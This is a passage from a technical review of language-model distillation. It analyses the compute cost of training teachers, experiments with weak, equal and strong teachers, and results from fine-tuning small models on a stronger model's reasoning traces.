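For small students, the teacher's share of training compute falls as the budget grows, because a modest teacher is good enough and the extra compute is better used on more distillation tokens. A large student needs a more capable teacher, so the share used to train the teacher rises at first. It falls once the student trains on so many tokens that teacher inference takes more compute than teacher training. The table is useful mainly to developers who have another reason to train a teacher, since supervised training would give a single student a lower loss for the same compute.

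A developer choosing among existing teachers faces a different trade-off, because the teachers' sizes and losses are already fixed. Busbridge and colleagues advise that at small compute budgets a large, weak teacher is better than a large, strong one, since a teacher that uses a lot of compute leaves the student with too few tokens to learn from a strong signal. This advice needs a direct test, because it is hard to reconcile with their published constants. In the earlier example of a 546-million-parameter student, the formula favoured a stronger teacher when the student had fewer tokens.

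### A passage that contradicts the main result

One appendix passage appears to give distillation an advantage even when the developer trains the teacher for a single student. Distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters of the compute of supervised training, and distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2 takes about half. Busbridge and colleagues say these savings apply when the compute for both the teacher's training and its inference is counted. But in the paragraph just before, they report that supervised training is always more efficient in that scenario. The ICML version repeats both statements.

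The fitted laws rule out the savings as described. Supervised training of the 500-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.4 takes about 39 billion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. If the developer used three quarters of that compute, all of it on the teacher, the teacher's loss would still be about 2.41. The formula never gives a student a lower loss than its teacher, so the student could not reach 2.4. For the 10-billion-parameter student, half the supervised compute would train a teacher to a loss of about 2.22, which is also above that student's target.

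The passage probably names the wrong scenario. Such savings are possible when the teacher already exists. In their conference slides, Busbridge and colleagues describe distillation as more efficient "when discounting teacher training" and mention recipes up to three times as efficient as the best supervised training. These savings should not count as evidence that a developer can save compute by training a new teacher for one student.

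### Sharing the cost of a teacher

Developers can also justify the compute spent on training a teacher by distilling several students from it. Busbridge and colleagues found that developers of distilled models sometimes trained a teacher for the purpose and sometimes reused an existing model, but none had reported how they considered total compute when choosing the teacher's size.

*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) works out the number of students needed in terms of energy instead of FLOPs. The study compares ordinary fine-tuning with distillation from stored probabilities and with training on text the teacher generated. The break-even number of students is

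N* = energy used by the teacher / energy saved on each student.

The saving is the difference in energy between training a student in the ordinary way and distilling one. Smaller students each save less energy, so the teacher's outputs must be reused more times to break even. The teacher's share of the total falls as 1/N with N students, so the first few students reduce it the most. The calculation covers only the energy used to produce the teacher's outputs, not the energy used to train the teacher.

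The 2025 formula predicts a loss of 2.205 for a 1-billion-parameter student distilled on 100 billion tokens from the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Supervised training needs about 185 billion tokens to reach the same loss, so distillation saves 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs of training per student. Running the teacher once over the text takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 2.7 times that saving.

| What the developer pays for | Students needed to break even |
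|---|---|
| One run of an existing teacher, with stored outputs | 3 |
| Training the teacher and one run, with stored outputs | 15 |
| A new run of the teacher for every student | Never breaks even |

The last row holds whether or not the teacher already exists, because each run uses more compute than the student saves. The developer has to store the outputs, and full probabilities for 100 billion tokens would fill about 13 petabytes. Busbridge and colleagues put all of C4 at about 2 trillion tokens and estimate that its probabilities would fill 260 petabytes, roughly as much data as the Large Hadron Collider collected in its first ten years. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities for each token, at six bytes per entry, reduces the 13 petabytes to about 77 terabytes.

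Few developers need fifteen 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same text. A real model family would contain a few students of different sizes, and each larger student would save more compute. Training the teacher is easier to justify if it is also a product, because the developer would then have trained it anyway. *February Papers* (Prince, Ribar and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the chip company Graphcore, points out that distillation still depends on somebody having a reason to train large models. A company that distils a competitor's model relies on the competitor to train the teacher.

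### The conflict with patient teachers

The finding that supervised training eventually catches up seems to conflict with the earlier work on image classifiers by Beyer and colleagues, whose students kept improving through extremely long distillation while training on labels led to overfitting. In the first version of their paper, Busbridge and colleagues called this a contradiction and were uncertain of its cause. They listed the differences between the two studies:

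| | Beyer and colleagues | Busbridge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition of data | Many repetitions | Very few |
| Variety of data | Few distinct examples | Many distinct tokens |
| Domain | Images | Language |
| Possible answers | Fewer categories, usually with one clear answer | Many tokens, often with several good answers |
| Models | Several designs for image recognition | Transformers of one design, with settings scaled by µP |

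In the final version, Busbridge and colleagues argue that the conflict is only apparent. Their own students also improved with longer distillation. The disagreement is about whether supervised training would have done better with the same resources, and they argue that Beyer and colleagues could not have seen supervised training do better. The image teachers had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, and the students had not. The image study, they say, had no supervised model with access to both that collection and the target images.

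This last claim is not quite right. On their four smaller datasets, Beyer and colleagues did include such a baseline, a ResNet-50 like the student, trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and then on the target images. It did much better than a network trained only on the target images and clearly better than a student distilled for 100 epochs, but students distilled for long enough surpassed it.

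The baseline does not settle the question either. Beyer and colleagues tuned its learning rate and another training setting, but did not try to match its total compute to that of the longest distillation runs, which lasted a million epochs for some datasets. The comparison also used a fixed set of target images, with only 1,020 in the smallest dataset.

Repetition is the most plausible explanation for the different results. When a supervised model trains on the same few images thousands of times, it memorises their labels, and further training makes it worse. A distilled student can keep learning because the teacher gives it a new answer for every new crop or blend of images. A supervised language model with a nearly endless supply of fresh text does not have this disadvantage. But no experiment has varied repetition alone, and the number of possible answers or the design of the models could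 also matter.

A test could hold a language model's training text fixed and increase the compute, which would bring it closer to the image experiments. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies this case, where compute is plentiful but text is scarce. Its teachers are ensembles of 300-million-parameter models that write new text for the student, so the student never has to repeat any. Students learned better from text written by the individual members of an ensemble than from text written by their averaged predictions. Even a single teacher of the student's own size worked, giving a student loss of 3.43. The result that supervised training catches up assumes that the developer has enough fresh text, so it does not show which method would work better when text is scarce.

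## Pretraining experiments with weak, equal and very strong teachers

The 2025 law covers students that learn only from a teacher's probabilities and describes the teacher by its loss alone. In May 2026, Taiming Lu and Zhuang Liu of Princeton University published *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, a set of pretraining experiments with a much wider range of teachers and mixing weights. Their results make it possible to test whether teacher loss is enough and to see what changes when the student also learns from real text.

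### Twenty-four teachers for one student

Lu and Liu trained teachers of four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They distilled each of the 24 teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, using six mixing weights (λ) from 0.2 to 1. They trained the baseline student on the same text in the same order without a teacher.

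They measured perplexity on held-out FineWeb-Edu pages ("in-domain") and on 11 other collections, including news, court cases, code and questions in 11 languages ("out-of-domain"). They also measured accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives percentage improvements over the baseline, which had an in-domain perplexity of 12.2. Each figure is for the λ that worked best on that measure.

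| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | In-domain gain (%) | Out-of-domain gain (%) | Benchmark gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion | 21.2 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 billion | 50 billion | 14.9 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 billion | 300 billion | 12.5 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 12.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
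| 3.8 billion | 300 billion | 8.3 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 10.0 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

A 1 percent reduction in perplexity lowers the cross-entropy loss by about 0.01 nats. The baseline's average benchmark accuracy is 40 percent, so a 1 percent relative gain is only about 0.4 percentage points.

The fourth row is the most surprising, because the teacher improved the student on all three measures even though it had the same size and amount of training and differed only in its random seed. The seed also changed which pages the teacher saw, so the teacher may have passed on something it learned from text the student never read.

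Pairs like this also show how much results vary by chance. At each size, Lu and Liu's teacher and baseline both trained on 50 billion tokens without distillation. The two 1.7-billion-parameter models differ by 0.3 percent in in-domain perplexity and by about 0.2 percent, on average, out of domain. Benchmark scores are noisier, and those of the two 3.8-billion-parameter models differ by 1.7 percent. Choosing the best of six λ values on the reported tests also makes every gain look slightly larger.

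The benchmarks give little evidence that weak teachers help. Lu and Liu highlight a gain of 1.3 percent with a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, but on five of the 15 benchmarks the baseline scored within 1.5 points of random guessing. The average gain on the other ten was 0.2 percent. The out-of-domain gains are more convincing, especially the 4.4 percent gain from the small teacher trained on 300 billion tokens.

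At the other extreme, making the teacher stronger eventually stopped helping. When the 8-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 80 billion, its loss fell by about 0.2 nats, but its student's in-domain gain slipped from 4.3 to 4.0 percent. It is less clear that the strongest teachers were worse than weaker ones. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the benchmark gain was 4.3 percent with the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8 percent with the 8-billion-parameter one. When Lu and Liu instead chose a single λ per teacher for all measures together, those gains were 3.2 and 2.8 percent, a difference well within the noise.

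Training on more text would have helped the student at least as much as distillation. Without a teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 11.5 after 80 billion tokens, slightly better than the best distilled student's 11.65 after 50 billion. The longer run takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while the distillation run takes about 9 × 10²⁰, not counting the compute used to train the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher.

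### Teachers with the same loss

The comparison below groups teachers by perplexity to test Busbridge and colleagues' finding that only the teacher's loss matters. It is a new calculation from Lu and Liu's published tables.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | In-domain gain (%) | Out-of-domain gain (%) | Benchmark gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
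| 3.8 billion | 30 billion | 11.2 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| 3.8 billion | 50 billion | 10.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 10.0 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 3.8 billion | 300 billion | 8.3 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 8.4 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 3.9 |

In-domain gains within each group differ by at most 0.4 points, which is close to the variation between random seeds. The claim therefore holds for the student's loss on text like its training text, the quantity the 2025 law predicts.

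It fails for out-of-domain text, which many users care about more. Among the three teachers with a perplexity of about 10, the small one with long training gave a gain of 7.6 percent and the large one with short training gave 5.4 percent. The pair at 11.2 shows the same pattern, but the pair near 8.3 does not. The differences are larger in pure distillation (λ = 1), so mixing in real text is not the cause. With pure distillation, the same three teachers gave in-domain gains of 1.6, 0.9 and 1.4 percent and out-of-domain gains of 4.9, 2.9 and 0.8 percent.

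Most of the out-of-domain difference comes from three of the 11 collections, two of code and one of questions in many languages. On the other eight, the average gains from the three teachers were 4.1, 3.4 and 3.8 percent, with no trend by size. On the multilingual questions, the gains were 22, 16 and 11 percent. The teachers' perplexities on those questions were 6.1, 8.4 and 9.6, so the teacher that was best at other languages also produced the largest gain. FineWeb-Edu is an English collection, and a teacher has to train on a lot of it to learn much of any other language. The teacher's average loss on FineWeb-Edu barely reflects its ability in those languages.

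A separate teacher loss for each kind of text might therefore predict the student better than one average, though this may not be enough for code. On one code collection, the three teachers had almost the same perplexity, between 14.8 and 15.1, but their students gained 16, 13 and 11 percent. With so few runs, the differences in gain could be chance, since two undistilled models with different seeds differed by more than 5 percent on that collection. The on-policy law mentioned earlier also predicts a better student from the smaller of two teachers with equal scores.

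### What real text adds

The choice of λ matters most for weak teachers, as the in-domain results show:

| Teacher | Gain in pure distillation (%) | Gain with the best λ (%) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | −68.7 | −2.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | −7.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | −5.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
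| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

With pure distillation, a teacher equal to the student made the student worse. It helped only when the student also learned from real text. The 2025 law gives the same result for pure distillation, where the two studies' methods match.

A simplified version of Menon and colleagues' trade-off between noisy text and an imperfect teacher can explain this. If V/N is the variance of the noise after N examples and B is the teacher's error, and the two are independent, the squared error of the mixed target is

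(1 − λ)² × V/N + λ² × B².

At λ = 0.2, the student avoids 36 percent of the noise variance but takes on only 4 percent of the teacher's squared error. Even a mediocre teacher can be worth using on those terms. The expression is smallest at

λ = (V/N) / (V/N + B²),

so the best λ should rise as the teacher improves and fall as the student gets more data. It should never be exactly zero, which suggests that the weakest teachers might have helped at a λ below 0.2, the lowest value Lu and Liu tried.

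The best λ for in-domain perplexity does rise with the teacher's quality, and the teacher's perplexity predicts it for all 24 teachers, whatever their size:

| Teacher's perplexity | Best λ |
|---|---|
| 12.5 or higher | 0.2 |
| 11.5 to 12.1 | 0.4 |
| 11.2 | 0.5 |
| 9.6 to 10.3 | 0.6 |
| 9.4 or lower | 0.8 |

These values apply only to this student. In related experiments where all models trained on 50 billion tokens, the best λ for the 8-billion-parameter teacher was 0.8 with students of 0.7 and 1.7 billion parameters, 0.5 with a 3.8-billion-parameter student and 0.4 with a student of its own size. A developer could therefore start from about 0.4 for an equal teacher and go higher for a better one.

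The best λ on benchmarks for the two largest teacher sizes rose and then fell as the teacher trained longer. For the 8-billion-parameter teacher, for example, it fell from 1.0 to 0.8. Lu and Liu think this means a student should rely less on a large teacher that has trained for very long. The best λ for in-domain perplexity did not fall, so benchmark noise could also explain the drop.

Lu and Liu also checked whether the teacher and the baseline student each had the true token among their ten most likely, for about 500,000 tokens. When only the teacher did, which was true of 2 to 5 percent of tokens, distillation lowered the student's perplexity by 30 to 40 percent. When only the baseline did, distillation raised perplexity by 55 to 65 percent. They conclude that real text helps by limiting the damage where the teacher is wrong. But part of this pattern would appear without distillation.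 The baseline got some of the tokens that only it predicted well right by luck, so a second undistilled student would also do worse on them.

Distillation lowered perplexity by 4 to 12 percent where the baseline was least certain of the next token, but by 1 percent or less where it was fairly certain. This result does not have the problem described above. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi had found the same pattern in GPT-2 and predicted it from the noise in real text.

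### Larger students and longer training

The benefit of an equal teacher was not limited to the 1.7-billion-parameter student. With 50 billion training tokens for both models, a teacher of the student's own size gave these gains:

| Parameters of both models | In-domain gain (%) | Out-of-domain gain (%) | Benchmark gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
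| 3.8 billion | 1.2 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 billion | 0.8 | 7.1 | 3.1 |

All three teachers smaller than the 8-billion-parameter student made it worse on in-domain text, by 0.6 to 3.2 percent, but improved it on other text by 1.4 to 4.8 percent.

In-domain gains also shrink with more data. Lu and Liu repeated the equal-teacher experiment with 300 billion tokens for both 1.7-billion-parameter models. At λ = 0.2, the in-domain gain fell from 1.0 to 0.2 percent, while the out-of-domain gain fell only from 3.0 to 2.8 percent. This is probably because the student soon has plenty of ordinary English web text but still sees few examples of code or other languages.

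*Pre-training under infinite compute* studies the case where all text is scarce, with models limited to 200 million tokens of web text that they could train on repeatedly. A 300-million-parameter student with a teacher of its own size reached a loss of 3.43, about 0.17 nats below the 3.60 or so that the study's fitted law predicts for an undistilled model of that size. The gain was 0.01 in Lu and Liu's equal-teacher experiment, which did not use text distillation. The law also gives 3.43 as the lowest loss that a single undistilled model of any size could reach on this text. Distilling an ensemble of eight models into one retained 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

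### Several attempts and copying from the prompt

Most stronger teachers were trained on more text than their students, so a gain from distillation may come from the extra text. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, removed this advantage by training an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens and then 1-billion-parameter students on the same trillion. The distilled student still did better on most standard language tests than the one trained without distillation.

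They object to comparing distillation with supervised training at equal compute. They argue that developers can run the teacher on cheaper hardware or save its probabilities while training it, and that developers will run short of text before they run short of compute. These are reasons to consider a different budget, but they don't contradict the earlier result about total compute.

Distillation helped most when a model had several attempts at a question. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. Goyal and colleagues trained students on 125 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. On school mathematics problems, the distilled and supervised students had similar pass@1, but pass@16 was about 27 percent with distillation and 23 percent without it. On two mathematics tests and one programming test, the student distilled with λ = 0.9 also had a higher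 pass@16 than a supervised student trained on twice as much text. Llama's much larger training set may have contributed to these gains, but pass@16 also improved on two of the three tests when the teacher was trained only on the same trillion tokens as the student.

A small example shows how pass@16 can rise without pass@1. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B, and A is right 60 percent of the time. A model that always answers A scores 60 percent however often it tries. One that picks either answer with equal probability scores 50 percent with one attempt, 75 percent with two and over 99.9 percent with 16. Goyal and colleagues prove that with k attempts the best probability for A is

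r^(1/(k−1)) / (1 + r^(1/(k−1))), where r = 0.6/0.4.

This is 0.6 for two attempts and 0.507 for 16. A model that will get many attempts should therefore give some probability to every plausible answer, and a teacher's probabilities show the student which answers are plausible.

An imperfect teacher can hinder the student when only one continuation is right, because it spreads some probability over wrong tokens, while the real text gives the right one with certainty. Language models answer questions about a prompt partly by copying from it, using circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and repeat what followed. Goyal and colleagues tested this copying with facts hidden in long documents and with passages that contradict common knowledge. Distillation's advantage shrank as the students' training text grew, and at a trillion tokens the distilled student was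 worse on both tests. It kept its advantage on ordinary reading comprehension.

Ignoring the teacher on the 15 percent of tokens where it was most certain recovered part of the loss without lowering scores on the standard language tests. Ignoring it on 30 percent brought no further benefit and lowered those scores.

They also compared three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama as teachers: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained on reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The reasoning version produced the best student, even on general tests such as sentence completion. Such training usually raises a model's loss on ordinary web text, so choosing a teacher by its loss alone would probably have favoured the base model.

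### Settings where stronger teachers kept helping

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FORKLEFT*, found no sign of saturation in a different kind of student, diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order and several at a time. The teachers were ordinary next-token models, and the training was on-policy and used mathematics questions. The table shows the average gain of a 4-billion-parameter student on ten benchmarks.

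| Teacher, from weakest to strongest | Student's average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.51 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.93 |

An 8-billion-parameter student gained 1.50 points on average with Qwen3-8B as teacher and 3.22 with Qwen3-30B. Small differences in these averages mean little, because three of the benchmarks have 45 questions or fewer. However, the smaller student scored higher with Qwen3-30B than with Qwen3-8B on nine of the ten benchmarks, and the larger student did so on all ten.

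The method favours strong teachers because it uses the teacher's probabilities only on questions that the teacher answers correctly and the student gets wrong. With the strongest teacher, these were about 30 percent of the training questions. The method uses a better teacher's probabilities on more questions, and the student never imitates the teacher on questions the teacher got wrong. The students had also finished pretraining, so these results do not contradict the saturation that Lu and Liu found. The strongest teacher may also have been too weak to reveal a turning point.

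Recommendation systems show diminishing returns from larger teachers, but no reversal. In *Rec-Distill*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distilled models that ByteDance uses to predict clicks, purchases and viewing on its video platforms. Distillation closed 73 percent of the performance gap between an undistilled 1-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and 65 percent of the gap when the teacher had 24 billion parameters. With a 184-million-parameter student and the 7-billion-parameter teacher, it closed 48 percent.

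A student can gain more from a better teacher even when it keeps a smaller share of the teacher's advantage. In one of their advertising tests, training the teacher on more data raised its advantage from 0.42 to 0.69 percent on a measure of ranking accuracy. The student's share of that advantage fell from 67 to 64 percent, but its own gain rose from 0.28 to 0.44 percent, although it trained on no extra data. In the terms of the 2025 law, the gap between student and teacher widened by less than the teacher improved.

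Real data mattered even more here than in Lu and Liu's experiments with strong teachers. A student that learned only from the teacher gained 0.03 percent, while one that also learned from what users did gained 0.36 percent. Ding and colleagues got the full 0.44 percent by splitting the end of the network into two branches. One branch learned from both the teacher and user behaviour. The other learned only from user behaviour and made the predictions shown to users.

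## Training smaller models on a stronger model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long solution, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace often includes false starts and corrections. Since early 2025, developers have made small models better at mathematics, science and programming by fine-tuning them on traces from a stronger model, a form of text distillation.

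The 2025 law does not cover this setting because its students started from random parameters. Students trained on reasoning traces have already been pretrained, and what they learned in pretraining can matter more than their size. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several base models on the same small teacher's traces. Qwen3-4B then solved 61.9 percent of the problems in four mathematics tests, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is twice as large, solved 28.2 percent.

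The student trains only on the tokens the teacher wrote, and researchers judge it by the share of problems it solves instead of by its loss. Accuracy can change a lot when loss barely changes. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, each a single prediction, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time solves 37 percent of the problems. At 99.9 percent it solves 90 percent, although its loss per step is only about 0.009 nats lower.

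### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A version of R1 from late in its training wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and readable ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned six openly available models on all of these roughly 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

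The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
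| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Accuracy rises steeply up to 14 billion parameters and slowly after that. Going from 14 to 32 billion adds 2.9 points on AIME, which is less than one of its 30 problems.

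DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without a teacher. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the Qwen2.5-32B base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the distilled model, and 40.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 57.2. The difference was smaller on GPQA Diamond (55.0 compared with 62.1) and MATH-500 (91.6 compared with 94.3).

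DeepSeek concluded that distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning to improve a small model. However, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, R1, which came from reinforcement learning on a model about twenty times larger. The two methods can also be combined, as reinforcement learning significantly improved the distilled students further.

### How accuracy grows with the number of traces

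In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) measured how two students improved as the training set grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 71.8 to 79.7 percent on average over five mathematics tests, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 77.9 to 80.6 percent. The last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points for Llama, and 0.5 and 0.1 for DeepSeek-Math. Each of these scores comes from a single run, and repeated runs with the largest training set varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the averages may have stopped rising.

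The tests may partly explain this. Four of the five consist mainly of school word problems, on which both students already scored between 84 and 95 percent. On the fifth test, MATH, which is harder, increasing the number of examples from roughly 65,000 to 88,900 still raised each student's score by almost two points.

Zhu and colleagues built the training examples by having the teacher correct each student's mistakes and choosing corrections whose opening steps the student was likely to produce itself. Llama scored 79.0 percent after training on 62,740 of these examples, compared with 75.9 percent after training on ordinary teacher solutions to the same problems.

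Larger datasets have continued to help on harder tests. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, describe four successive public datasets and the 7-billion-parameter students trained on them:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
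| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Dataset size cannot explain all of this. The last dataset was only a fifth larger than the one before, yet the AIME 2025 score rose by 14.6 points. For that version, Guha and colleagues switched to a different teacher, QwQ-32B, and ran over 1,000 smaller experiments to choose the questions and the rest of the recipe. They found that having the teacher answer each question several times can enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold, with significant gains, and that removing wrong answers made no significant difference.

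Scores from different teams are hard to compare. DeepSeek reported a score of 49.1 percent on GPQA Diamond for its distilled 7-billion-parameter student, but Guha and colleagues measured 33.2 percent for the same model.

*NaturalThoughts* (2025) also reports steady gains from adding examples, and on tests that need both knowledge and reasoning the gains had not levelled off at 500,000. Its 70-billion-parameter student, trained on 100,000 traces, beat DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter student on three such tests, although DeepSeek had used the same teacher and more data. But when Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) distilled the debates of several copies of a model into one student in *AgentArk*, simply adding more traces did not improve the student.

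Studies that vary the number of traces usually vary the amount of training too, because a student that passes once through a larger dataset gets more parameter updates. When *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of updates fixed, repeating a small set of traces many times worked substantially better than going once through a larger set. Some of the benefit attributed to more traces in other studies may therefore come from longer training.

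### The search for a law

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to a fitted law for reasoning traces. It sorts the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty. On the hard ones, accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of training examples, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points, until accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent.

Other work uses the term "scaling law" more loosely. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) describes a "potential scaling law" in the scores of published models that different teams fine-tuned from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) studies students pruned from their teachers. It finds that the effect of dataset size depends on whether the examples include reasoning and on how much of the student the training can change, so one curve would not describe every method.

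Simple extrapolation can be far off, as the OpenThoughts scores show. A line fitted to the scores at 17,000 and 114,000 examples, against the logarithm of the number of examples, predicts 41 percent on AIME 2025 and 59 percent on GPQA Diamond at 1.2 million. The actual scores were 53 and 54 percent. The recipe changed along the way, so this is not a fair test of a scaling law, but developers do change their recipes as they scale up.

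Nobody appears to have published a scaling law for training on traces that combines student size, number of traces and teacher quality, and tested it on larger models than those used to fit it. The nearest equivalent, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, tests its predictions on the largest student and teacher, but for on-policy training.

### Small students and long traces

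Such a law would also have to describe how well a teacher suits its student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared two teachers of 32 billion parameters, one writing long traces and the other short solutions. They also compared a teacher of 3 billion parameters with one of 72 billion. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

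| Student's parameters | Short solutions | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse with long traces, and larger ones did better. Only the smallest student did clearly worse with the larger teacher. Differences of less than a point mean little, because each student answered each problem once and two of the tests have only 30 and 40 problems. The four Llama students showed much the same pattern.

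The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored higher when trained on a mixture of one long trace for every four short solutions (45.9) than when trained on either kind alone.

These results do not establish a minimum model size for learning from long traces. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 83.9 percent of MATH-500 after training on such traces, but it started from a base model specialised in mathematics and was trained on about a hundred times as many examples. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that the disadvantage was smaller for small models specialised in mathematics, and they suspect that small general models lack the necessary background knowledge.

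Mistral had similar trouble with a 3-billion-parameter model. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture that included reasoning traces made the model brittle and wordy, and it often repeated itself without finishing. Training it to match a teacher's probabilities reduced the problem, but this requires access to those probabilities as well as the teacher's text.

### Why a 32-billion-parameter teacher can beat a 671-billion-parameter one

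Yang and colleagues tested the choice of teacher more widely, with 11 teachers and five base models as students. Each teacher wrote a trace for each of 5,000 mathematics problems, and the team repeated the whole procedure three times. The table gives average scores on four tests for five of the teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
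|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

QwQ-32B scored lower than both the 235-billion-parameter teacher and R1, but it produced a better student than the former in all five cases and a better student than R1 in four. Guha and colleagues had also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1. The smallest teacher, with 4 billion parameters, produced the best students on average. Across the 11 teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's own score and the average score of its students is only about 0.2.

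Similarity between student and teacher explains part of this. Four of the five students are Qwen models, as are the four teachers with the best average results, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were poor teachers. But the Llama student also did best with a Qwen teacher.

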